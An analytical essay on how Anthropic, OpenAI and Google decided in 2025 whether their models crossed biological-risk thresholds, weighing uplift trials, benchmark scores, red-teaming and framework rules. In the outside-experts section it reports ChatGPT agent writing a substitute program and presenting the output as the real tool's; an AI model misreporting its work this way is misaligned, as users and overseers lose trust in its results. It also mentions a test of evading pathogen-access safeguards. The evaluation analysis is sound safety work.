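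The new rubric made the earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, look less dangerous by lowering its uplift ratio from 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic left the threshold at 2.8, even though models scored lower under the new rubric. If the old rubric raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's (2.1 ÷ 1.53, or about 1.37), Opus 4's uplift would have been about 3.5, well over the threshold. Nobody can test that assumption from the published figures, but the comparison does suggest that a score of 2.53 in May was a worse sign than the same score would have been in February.

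The regraded comparison is also imperfect. Participants in May had a research tool that Anthropic did not list for the February trials, and some came from a different contractor. The tool may explain part of the gain. A real novice would have had the tool too, so this matters less for assessing the danger than for judging how much the model itself had improved.

### How uncertain is 2.53?

Anthropic reported the averages with plus-or-minus figures of 13 points for the control group, 13 for the Opus 4 group and 11 for the Sonnet 4 group. The section on the trial does not define these figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, or measures of the uncertainty in each average.

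If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average, the typical size of its chance error, would be 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. This is 17% of the control group's 25 and 7% of the Opus 4 group's 63. For a ratio of two independent averages, the percentages combine as √(0.17² + 0.07²), or about 19%, so the standard error of the 2.53 ratio is nearly 0.5. The range within one standard error is about 2.1 to 3.0, and an approximate 95% range is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include the 2.8 line.

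Other readings widen the range. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic treats such figures as margins of error when it compares how often its models refuse harmful requests. If the 13 points are a 95% margin of error, the range for Opus 4 is about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are a standard error, it is wider still. Under every reading, the trial does not exclude an uplift of 2.8, so Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out the threshold is statistically sound.

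Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because small changes in a small denominator move the ratio a lot. If the people without a model had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8. That difference is about half a standard error.

The same calculation makes the earlier clearance of Sonnet 3.7 less certain. If the February groups also had about nine people each, the 95% range reached roughly 3.0 among the outside recruits and 2.9 among the employees, so neither trial alone ruled out an uplift of 2.8. Pooling the two trials lowers the upper end to about 2.7, just under the line. Anthropic did not raise this problem in February, and it did not give a statistical reason in May, when it compared the central estimate with the line and judged the gap too small.

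The comparison between the two new models is more reliable because it doesn't involve the control group. People with Opus 4 outscored people with Sonnet 4 by 21 points. On the standard-deviation reading, the standard error of that difference is under 6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### The other tests

The remaining tests for the ASL-3 threshold relied on questions, automated tasks and expert conversations. The next table shows the scored tests with the cutoffs Anthropic used in May. Where Anthropic gave only a ranking for Sonnet 3.7, the table does too.

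| Test | Line | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Under 0.50 rules out, over 0.80 rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Beats or matches experts on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Over the line | Over the line, below Sonnet 3.7 | Over the line, slightly above Sonnet 3.7 |
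| Laboratory questions from FutureHouse | Human level on all four sets | Behind Opus 4 on three sets | Close to human level | Human level or better on three sets |

Scores rose most clearly on the long-form tasks, which SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped to build. Each task requires a model, working as an agent with software tools, to complete a long chain of steps that combines design work with laboratory instructions. Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the line Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic did not treat this as a finding that the model had crossed the threshold and said only that the two scores increased its level of concern. This may be because it had said in February, of an earlier score, that this evaluation alone could not settle the matter either way.

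The scoring of these tasks favours the model. The figure for task 1 is the best of five attempts. The figure for task 2 is a "pass@5" score, which usually means the share of steps a model gets right at least once in five tries, and Anthropic reported the highest score that any tested version reached. If each try had the same independent chance of success, Opus 4's 0.720 would correspond to about 22% per try and Sonnet 4's 0.635 to about 18%. A generous score suits a test meant to rule danger out, but it is less suitable for ruling danger in, because a novice with five answers still has to know which one is correct. Anthropic made the same argument about its creative biology questions, and there it preferred Opus 4's average of 0.45 to its 0.81 on the best of 30 attempts.

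The gains on both tasks came mainly from computational design and much less from the laboratory instructions. This makes the result weaker evidence for a threshold concerned with novices, since beginners may struggle with the lab work.

In February, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7% on a 13-part long-form virology task, under what it called the most conservative scoring. In May, it ranked Sonnet 3.7 below Sonnet 4 on both tasks, which put it below 0.55 on one and 0.635 on the other. The two sets of results can't be on the same scale. The tasks, the scoring or the selection of attempts had changed, and Anthropic did not explain the change. As with the planning trial, the newer method gave the older model a lower score.

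Opus 4 showed no advance on the knowledge questions. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions on sensitive topics, and outside experts graded the answers by hand, comparing them with those of novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with doctorates. Anthropic set the threshold at 27, which meant matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each scored 17. Sonnet 3.7 scored 18 according to the May card and 17 according to the February card. A difference of one question is well within the noise of hand grading, and Anthropic called the test's reliability low.

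Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the human average on the virology test described in the previous section. Anthropic lowered the test's threshold between the two cards. In February, a model reached it only by showing consistent expert-level performance across all sub-fields, but by May matching the experts' average was enough. The lower threshold would have counted against Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic had already cleared that model. It did not decide the verdict on Opus 4 either, because Anthropic declared the test saturated.

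In February Anthropic called FutureHouse's laboratory question sets saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3. In May it used them again with the same threshold. Opus 4 fell short of it because the model was well below human level at interpreting figures, but this result can add little reassurance because Anthropic had already discarded the test.

Anthropic also ran a SecureBio exercise on whether a model could defeat the checks that synthetic DNA suppliers apply to orders, and no model completed it. The remaining biology tests concerned ASL-4, which is about help for state programmes, and Opus 4 performed much like its predecessor on them. It averaged 0.45 on the creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computational biology tasks, all three models fell clearly below the level that would call for concern. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect",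 in which each model looks much like the last while the series gradually crosses a threshold, so it did not treat the creative biology result as strong reassurance.

### Why Sonnet 4 passed

Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day it declined to clear Opus 4. It had put both models through the same tests in the same weeks, under the same policy and rubric, and in both cases it had the same filters ready and faced the same outside pressures. Those shared conditions can't by themselves explain why the verdicts differed.

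Sonnet 4 did not clearly pass every test. It scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two long-form tasks, both in the middle range where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation, and it exceeded the threshold on the virology test. The planning trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released, so the final model's uplift may be higher than the 1.70 measured. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the outcome.

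If Anthropic had adopted a strict rule that spring that any failed rule-out test triggers ASL-3, Sonnet 4 would also have needed the safeguards, as would Sonnet 3.7, which had failed the same kinds of test in February. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on the long-form tasks. That is a lenient standard when the testers had set out to rule out the need for ASL-3, and it comes closer to requiring proof of danger than the policy does.

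Opus 4 stood out for its score of 0.83 on the first long-form task, its uplift of 2.53, and the reports of the expert testers. Deloitte's staff found that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 4 had "not improved enough" to require ASL-3. This compares the model with its predecessor, while the policy is about how far the model is from the threshold. The two approaches give the same answer only if the predecessor was itself a safe distance from the threshold. They can also diverge over time through the gradual drift that Anthropic worried about in its creative biology test.

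Anthropic said in the system card that Sonnet 4 "remained below" the thresholds of concern and, slightly more strongly, in the safeguards report that it "did not approach" them. The weaker statement fits the middle-zone scores better.

Anthropic had decided in advance to protect its next *most advanced* model. That model was Opus 4, not Sonnet 4, so the decision would have separated the two whatever the tests found. This weakens the natural experiment as evidence that the test results determined the safeguards, and supports the reinterpretation account on that point. It does not explain the 21-point gap between the two groups of participants, whose scores came from outside graders.

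As with the virology scores, part of the jump may come from comparing a larger model with mid-sized ones. Uplift under the new rubric rose only 11% between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, from 1.53 to 1.70, so most of the jump came with the larger model. The source of the jump doesn't matter for a decision about that model, but it is a reason not to read the figures as a sudden acceleration in the spring of 2025.

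### The red-teamers' "qualitatively different"

The most striking evidence for something new is the outside red-teamers' remark about a qualitative difference, which is not quantified. Anthropic attributed the remark to "several" partners in the system card and to "some" in the safeguards report. It did not name these partners, publish their reports or describe the difference they had noticed.

In one exercise, documented in outline, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days talking with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both with and without safeguards. They looked for the points at which each model would help or fail an attacker. They had no preset threshold and had to judge whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. They saw some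 improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm.

They also found that both models still made critical errors. In its February card, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented real-world success. In its May card, it wrote that the new models' errors would have done so "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that some would succeed.

Conversations of this kind can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to score, such as keeping a long project on track or noticing a user's mistake. Anthropic was concerned about help over many steps, so a tester's impression after days of use is relevant evidence, and arguably closer to the threat than exam questions. But impressions can't be compared precisely across models. In February, Anthropic reported that some experts had also seen "notable improvements" in Sonnet 3.7's knowledge of certain areas, and it still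 cleared that model for release under ASL-2.

Another outside expert was much less impressed. For the ASL-4 assessment, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with versions of Opus 4 that lacked safeguards. This expert found some help in at least one place but rated the model about as capable as a similar version of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded from this exercise that Opus 4 "did not represent an overall advance in model capabilities". The two findings are compatible because this expert was assessing whether the model could help other experts devise novel threats, and a model may offer a beginner much more than its predecessor did while adding almost nothing for a specialist. Still, not everyone who tested the model found it qualitatively different.

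Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic published none of their findings on biology, so readers can't use them to settle the disagreement.

### Epoch AI's review and Anthropic's defence

Three weeks after the release, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published a review of biological testing at eight AI companies. They found Anthropic the most thorough. It ran ten kinds of test on Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and set more explicit thresholds. But the reviewers said they still had to take the company's account largely on trust.

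The reviewers complained that Anthropic had not explained where the planning trial's 2.8 and 5 thresholds came from or published the rubric behind the 25% score. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric might guide an attacker, but Anthropic also left out the range of possible scores, which is hardly dangerous information. The reviewers also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result creates extra work. A company that announces a worrying result about its own model is not acting on that incentive, though other incentives could push the opposite way.

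Epoch AI thought that the existing tests largely missed two obstacles that sceptics stress, physical skill and access to laboratories. The reviewers added that sceptics might overstate the importance of physical skill, because the virologists they cited did not treat it as clearly more important than other bottlenecks. They gave the virology test more weight than other question sets and counted it as the one common benchmark that models had not saturated, meaning that models were not yet approaching the maximum score. Anthropic had called the test saturated, but it meant that its models had passed the human average, after which the test could no longer help to clear them.

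The case for the precaution, that the tests left the danger plausible, depends on little that was specific to Opus 4. The tests were no better at ruling out the danger in February, when Sonnet 3.7 scored in the middle zone on one and above the human average on another. Applied consistently, the argument would have justified safeguards for Sonnet 3.7 too, so it supports a heavier burden of proof more than it confirms a new ability.

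Anthropic set out its case on 5 September 2025 in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* It described biological attacks as low-probability, high-impact events and said that people inside the company debated the size of the risk. Its main evidence was the planning trial, in which people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, wrote much better plans with far fewer critical failures than people with the internet alone. Anthropic presented this as an update to a similarly designed 2023 experiment that had found no significant uplift. Models had improved greatly since then, and Anthropic argued that they were now showing "clearer warning signs".

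That comparison spans about a year and a half and covers models that Anthropic had released without ASL-3. In Anthropic's own February trials, people with Sonnet 3.7 had already scored about twice as high as people without it, so the change from no measurable uplift to a sizeable one came before Opus 4. The same is true of the other main piece of evidence, the virology test, which Anthropic itself had set aside in May as saturated.

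Anthropic acknowledged that written trials were "imperfect proxies" for laboratory work. It mentioned a very small laboratory pilot from 2024 that had found no uplift, and said it was helping to pay for the Frontier Model Forum's larger trial. In September, more than three months after promising to keep evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, it still described that protection as precautionary.

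## OpenAI's verdict on ChatGPT agent, July 2025

### On the cusp, twice

OpenAI said its models were close to the High threshold for biological threats five months before it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached it. In the *Deep research System Card* of 25 February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological threats, on a scale from Low to Critical. Deep research carries out multi-step research on the web and runs on an early version of o3. Medium meant that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. High, the next level, meant that it could meaningfully help novices create one. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of High, and that it expected them to cross that threshold in the near future.

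At the time, OpenAI worked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Staff used "indicators" to match test results to risk levels. When a model met or approached an indicator, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group looked further before settling the rating. The company could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place.

The second version, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels because, OpenAI said, they had played no operational part in its work. Of the two remaining levels, High covers capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Critical covers capabilities that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the category, leaving biology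 and chemistry.

The release rule also changed. OpenAI had been re-running its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now called flawed. Under the new rule, the panel judges whether each safeguard works and whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both versions let OpenAI release a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, so the revision did not create the option OpenAI used in July. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the High and Critical thresholds still triggered responses and that the new text gave no details of the capability tests.

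The novice threshold stayed the same in substance from February to April. February's High level was already about helping novices with known threats, and April's wording added a comparison with the tools available in 2021. More importantly for the July verdict, the April text governed both o3 and ChatGPT agent, so a change in the written policy does not explain why OpenAI treated them differently.

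o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini were the first models OpenAI launched under the new text. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any category. The biology section repeated February's assessment almost word for word, including the cusp and the near future. It did not explain what kept o3 on the lower side of the line. The framework says that the panel may clear a model if its automated tests stay below their "indicative thresholds", the scores OpenAI fixes in advance, but the o3 card gives no such thresholds for biology. Readers could see how o3 had done but not how much better it would have had to do.

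### The June forecast

On 18 June OpenAI went further, saying in a post on its website, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It said o3 remained below that threshold, although it had already fitted o3 and other current models with early versions of the safeguards it was planning. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse, but said it wanted to be proactive given the stakes.

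Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was worried about people copying threats that experts already knew well. He did not think models were yet helping anyone invent new ones. He also said that blocking 99% of harmful use would not be enough and that the filters had to be nearly perfect.

The company released ChatGPT agent 29 days later. The June post shows that OpenAI expected to treat a model as High soon, and that it had begun building and deploying the safeguards before it published results for any such model. The post named no model and gave no date, so it did not announce a verdict on the agent. Anthropic had committed in advance to the stronger safeguards for Opus 4, whereas OpenAI only made a forecast.

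OpenAI may also have had early results from the agent when it wrote the post, since it regularly runs biology tests on models during training. The July card describes four rounds of attacks by the UK AI Security Institute on o3 and early versions of the agent's protections, with fixes between them, which must have taken some time. A forecast based on biology tests during training would be evidence about the new model. The post doesn't mention any such tests and refers only to upcoming models in general.

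A strong expectation can decide a verdict when the tests are weak. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model will be over the threshold. A model over the threshold would score like o3 60% of the time, and a model under it would do so 80% of the time. If the new model does score like o3, the panel should lower its estimate, but only to 43% (0.30 ÷ 0.70). It still could not rule out the danger, mainly because of what it believed before the test.

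### Four automated tests

OpenAI ran the same four automated biology tests on o3 and the agent. It tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer every request, even unsafe ones, to learn what a model could do without its safeguards.

| Test | Design | Reference point | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Long answers on five stages of creating a threat, graded by another model | 20% in each stage | Above 20% in all five | Above 20% in all five |
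| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, one answer each | Human average, 40% | Above | Above, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions on faulty laboratory procedures | Median of 19 PhD scientists, 42%; their consensus, 54% | 43% with browsing | Best of the models tested, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80th percentile of PhD experts, 63%; their consensus, 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

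The agent passed only reference points that o3 had already passed. Even GPT-4o, from spring 2024, had scored above the human average on the virology questions. OpenAI had warned in April that the long-form questions were nearing saturation. The tacit-knowledge set is the cleanest of the four because OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote it and never published it, so a browsing model can't look up the answers. The agent scored in the same broad range as o3 on that set too.

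The ProtocolQA results fit worst with the view that test scores drove the decision. In April, OpenAI published a score of 43% for the browsing version of o3, one point above the median scientist, and classified o3 as below High. In July the agent scored below the median scientist, and OpenAI treated it as High. The test has 108 questions, so o3 beat the median by only about one question. But if beating the median had mattered, OpenAI would have treated o3 as High and the agent as below High.

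OpenAI attributed part of the reversal to contamination, which occurs when a model with web access finds the answers to a published test, or discussion of them, so that its score measures searching rather than problem-solving. Between April and July, OpenAI removed more of the contaminated results, and o3's score fell below the published 43%. The agent ranked first under the newer method, so there was a gain over o3. As with Anthropic's planning trial, the revised method made the older model look less capable than it had when OpenAI cleared it.

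A browsing model's ability to find answers is relevant to safety, because a correct fix helps a novice whether the model worked it out or found it on an obscure page. For a threshold that concerns help to novices, excluding answers the model looked up may understate the danger. This applies only where an ordinary search would have failed, since OpenAI's 2021 baseline includes search engines.

These tests don't show a jump, and OpenAI did not claim one. The stronger evidence for something new comes from the outside experts OpenAI brought in for what its framework calls "deep dives", which are slower, more expensive checks on the automated results.

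### What the outside experts found

SecureBio did the most to compare the agent directly with o3. Eight members of its AI team used the helpful-only version of the agent through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They picked questions from SecureBio's own tests, some "hard" ones that o3 usually got wrong and some that o3 always got right, to see whether the agent could answer more.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 easier questions and failed the 15 hard ones, just as o3 did. On two unpublished tests that SecureBio built in the same way, one about practical work with dangerous pathogens and one about general molecular biology, the agent scored below o3. SecureBio attributed the lower scores to a technical problem. During testing, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, so these two results are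 weak evidence of its abilities.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a very difficult test that SecureBio assembled from the work of highly experienced biologists. SecureBio chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because a model with an independent 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The choice of questions also favoured the agent, because SecureBio selected them for o3's failures and for the agent's main strength. That was a sensible way to look for new abilities, but it can't show how common they are.

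SecureBio also set the agent practical tasks on a computer, with mixed results:

- On a task that involved designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, it got a perfect score in nearly every run.
- On a task about getting around a safeguard on access to pathogens, it was partly successful and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- On a task that needed a specialised protein-design program, it failed to install the program, wrote its own substitute and presented the output as if the real program had produced it. SecureBio had seen o3 fail in the same way.

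Two virologists from the team, with six and ten years of experience with dangerous human viruses, then spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach, and that it could cover background, planning and practical advice in one exchange. SecureBio's remark about qualitatively new capabilities refers to these findings, which are more specific than anything Anthropic published about a similar comment from its own red-teamers. They suggest greater convenience, completeness and search ability rather than deeper biological knowledge.

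Seven more experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only agent and filled in a survey. They rated its success at about 7.7 on average, on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed close to the level of a specialist at answering questions and planning. It was weaker on tasks that required it to act, such as operating biological design software, which was the kind of work that distinguished it from a chatbot. Its weaker performance was partly due to incomplete answers and technical faults. OpenAI also asked the experts to compare the agent with other models they knew, but reported no results from that part of the survey.

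The same experts thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement, would gain most. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts saw the real danger in a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. OpenAI's threshold covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so this finding leaves the central question open. It supports substantial uplift for people somewhat above that level and possible uplift for unusually determined people at it.

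A final group, from the national-security contractor Signature Science, tested whether the agent could help design a new biological weapon and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources. The test concerned the Critical level and isn't evidence for or against a verdict on High.

### The quiz for novices

OpenAI also ran a controlled comparison with people who had no biology background, which the card reports under safeguards rather than capabilities. It tested an early version of the finished product with its protections switched on. A vendor recruited contractors from other scientific and technical fields, who spent at least a day getting to know the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating one known threat. The contractors took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with the agent.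 Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

| | Without the agent | With the agent | Uplift (ratio) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quiz | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Second quiz | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The plus-or-minus figures are 95% confidence intervals. A p-value usually tests whether there was any effect, but OpenAI tested whether the agent had a *large* effect, which it set in advance at 0.6 standard deviations. Judging from the published intervals, that is about 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. The high p-values mean that the data gave no support for an effect above that size, not that the agent made no difference. Reversing the test gives fairly good evidence that the true effect was smaller.

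A moderate effect remains possible. If we treat the groups as independent, the difference on the first quiz was 5.8 points better, with a 95% range from about 3 points worse to 15 points better. On the second quiz it was about 1 point worse, with a range from 13 points worse to 11 better. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so the study could easily miss a gain of five or ten points.

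The quiz is even weaker evidence about the agent's underlying ability. The High threshold concerns what a model can do before a developer adds safeguards. In this study the agent could refuse to answer and OpenAI's filters could block its replies, so a flat result may only mean that the protections worked. OpenAI used the result as reassurance that novices could not extract dangerous help from the protected product. The participants also had less relevant training than the people the threshold describes. A trial comparable to Anthropic's planning exercise would have given novices the helpful-only version, and the card includes no such trial. In June, OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices, using harmless substitute tasks.

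### Scores, tools or standards

The best candidate for new evidence is the agent's skill at gathering and combining sources, which SecureBio noticed and which was tested by the literature questions. How new that skill was depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI had already introduced o3 in April as a model that could browse the web and run code, and browsing had raised o3's score on the tacit-knowledge test by seven points. ChatGPT agent added a visual browser that can click and type on websites, a terminal for running code, and connections to the user's own files and accounts. It also used the multi-step research methods of deep research.

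Deep research is therefore the more informative comparison. It ran on an early version of the same underlying model and had been able to search the web at length since February, and OpenAI had rated it Medium. SecureBio's published findings don't compare the agent with deep research on the tasks where the agent beat o3. If deep research could already do much of this work, the ability existed for five months before OpenAI acted on it. Otherwise, the combination of searching with stronger reasoning and longer chains of action was new in July. OpenAI could have settled this by giving deep research the ten literature questions.

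OpenAI also found little difference between the agent and o3 in cybersecurity and in research tasks relevant to AI self-improvement, and kept both models below High in those categories. A large advance in the underlying model would probably have improved those results too. The gain in biology seems to have come mostly from better access to published knowledge, with little change in the model's ability to reason about it.

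This fits OpenAI's argument that minor gains can add up to crossing a threshold. The reasoning is sound for a threshold with a fixed baseline, but it applies to o3 too, and OpenAI applied it only to the model after o3. OpenAI had said in February that its models were already "on the cusp", and o3 was stronger than the models before it, so another minor gain might have put it over the threshold.

### AI Lab Watch and OpenAI's staff

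The blog AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety commitments, made a similar point within about a week of the launch. Its post *ChatGPT Agent* judged that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. The post agreed that the agent might give novices meaningful help, but objected to the earlier clearance of o3, which had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. It said that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 fell short of giving meaningful help, and that it was unclear what test result the company would find concerning.

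AI Lab Watch called the agent's safeguards moderately robust and judged OpenAI's work on the release similar in quality to that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It did not accuse OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. It also pointed out that OpenAI had argued until July that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and that its case now depended on safeguards for the first time. If the reviewer is right about o3, the verdict corrected an earlier mistake, and OpenAI became willing in July to act on evidence it already had.

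OpenAI's staff had defended the decision on social media at the launch, before that analysis appeared. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was the employee who had called an unprotected release deeply irresponsible. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the claim that models offer only what a search would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He called the risk "very real", citing OpenAI's evaluations and its outside experts. He said the company worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons because materials are less of an obstacle in biology, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, he said, the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge and skill and give advice closer to a specialist's.

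Barak's statement is a serious answer to people who doubted the danger altogether, but only a partial answer to AI Lab Watch. He compares July 2025 with 2024, and deep research and o3 came out in between. Someone could accept all of his statement and still conclude that OpenAI should have classified o3 as High in April. His remark about specialist-level advice matches what the seven experts reported, but his remark about knowledge being the main barrier is more open to dispute, because the same experts stressed that beginners would still lack practical skills.

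In a public post at the launch, Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that High capability applies when a model, before any safeguards, "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse", even if the risk is not certain. Under the framework's definition, the model *can* provide meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. Gu's "could" makes uncertainty part of the threshold, so a model on the cusp would arguably qualify, and so would o3. Gu also wrote that before this launch the team's work had consisted of analysing capabilities and planning safeguards, and that safeguards were now an operational requirement.

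Barak and Gu both described the agent as the first model OpenAI had *classified* as High. OpenAI worded the system card more carefully, saying it had decided to *treat* the launch as High.

### "Definitive evidence" as a standard of proof

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a threshold from all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods are. The framework's indicative thresholds mark only the point at which a model *may* have reached the level, and it doesn't use "definitive evidence" as a test. Although the framework gives no percentage, its standard seems closer to a balance of probabilities than to proof beyond reasonable doubt. By saying that it lacked definitive evidence, OpenAI reported falling short of a stricter test than its own policy sets.

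This leaves it unclear what the panel believed. If it thought the agent was probably over the threshold but could not prove it, the framework already allowed a formal finding that the model had crossed, and the word "precautionary" understates the company's view. If it thought the agent was probably below the threshold, with a worrying chance that it was not, the decision was stricter than the policy required, because the framework allowed OpenAI to clear the agent, at least if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. OpenAI said the panel had recommended treating the launch as High, but not how likely the panel thought a crossing was.

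Suppose, for illustration, that the panel put the chance that o3 had crossed the threshold at 30% and the chance that the agent had at 40%. Requiring 95% certainty, or even a better-than-even chance, would clear both models, while applying safeguards at 20% would catch both. Only a cut-off between 30% and 40% would separate them, and OpenAI never published one. Alternatively, the company may have used a demanding standard in April and a precautionary one in July. The published results are compatible with either explanation, because the gap between the models was small and the company gave reasons only for the July decision.

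OpenAI's practice after the verdict slightly favours the second possibility. If it had adopted a precautionary standard for every model near the threshold, o3 and o4-mini would have been obvious candidates for review, since they were already in public use. But in the July card, OpenAI still labelled o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology" when comparing its safety training with the agent's. On difficult prompts from expert red-teamers, training alone kept the agent's answers safe 88% of the time, against 78% for o4-mini.

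The two classifications differed less in practice than in name, because OpenAI had already given o3 early versions of the same protections. The agent got a fuller set, including a fast filter that screened all its traffic for biology and a second model that checked flagged conversations for dangerous content. The framework also requires tighter security against theft for a High model. AI Lab Watch found it unclear whether OpenAI claimed to have met that standard, because the card referred to "associated safeguards" and covered security in one general paragraph.

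## Google's verdict on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

### An alert below the threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, sets two thresholds. The upper one is the capability threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level. For CBRN weapons, it is Uplift Level 1. The lower one is the alert threshold, which Google attaches to a set of tests called early warning evaluations. A model that meets the alert threshold might reach the capability threshold before Google runs the tests again.

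Google needs the lower alert threshold because it tests its strongest models only at intervals, unless one looks like an exceptional advance. If abilities grow fairly smoothly and the current model falls short of the alert, no new model should cross the capability threshold before the next round. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which covers the model that preceded Deep Think, Google said it could "assume" this. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later technical report on the whole model family, it said only that such a crossing was unlikely. Google had already described a buffer of this kind in the first version of the framework, in May 2024.

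When a model meets an alert threshold, Google's staff judge how close it is to the capability threshold and write a response plan, which can call for anything from extra testing to a halt on release. When a model reaches the capability threshold, Google must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an appropriate level. A governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The framework had no category for a model that may have reached the capability threshold.

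Google had earlier applied the rule as intended in cybersecurity, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In spring 2025 the model met the alert threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. Google judged that it had not reached the capability threshold, and promised to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

Deep Think met the CBRN alert threshold, but this time Google could not say whether the model had also reached the capability threshold. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* blurred this distinction. It took the alert to mean that the model could give attackers with few resources significant help towards weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the definition of the capability threshold.

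Google nevertheless took most of the steps its framework prescribes for a model over the capability threshold. It added filters against dangerous answers, limits on use, and monitoring in which software flags suspicious conversations for review by people, including weapons specialists. Its Responsibility and Safety Council examined a safety case before launch. Under the framework, a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1 also needs a certain level of protection against theft. Google DeepMind said that its security already met that level, so the verdict required no new security standard.

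### A buffer that did not hold

Google says the alert threshold lies "significantly below" the capability threshold. A model that has just met the alert threshold should therefore still be clearly short of the capability threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in cybersecurity. But Google described Deep Think as "at" the alert threshold and, in the same document, said it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

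This could have happened because Deep Think improved enough to jump most of the buffer at once, or because Google's measurements were so uncertain that the buffer offered little protection. To illustrate the second explanation, suppose the alert is at 70, the capability threshold is at 100, and any measurement could be wrong by 30 points. Google could clear a model measured at 65, since its true level would be at most 95, but not a successor measured at 72, which could be as high as 102. A measured gain of seven points changes the verdict, although neither model is likely to be near 100.

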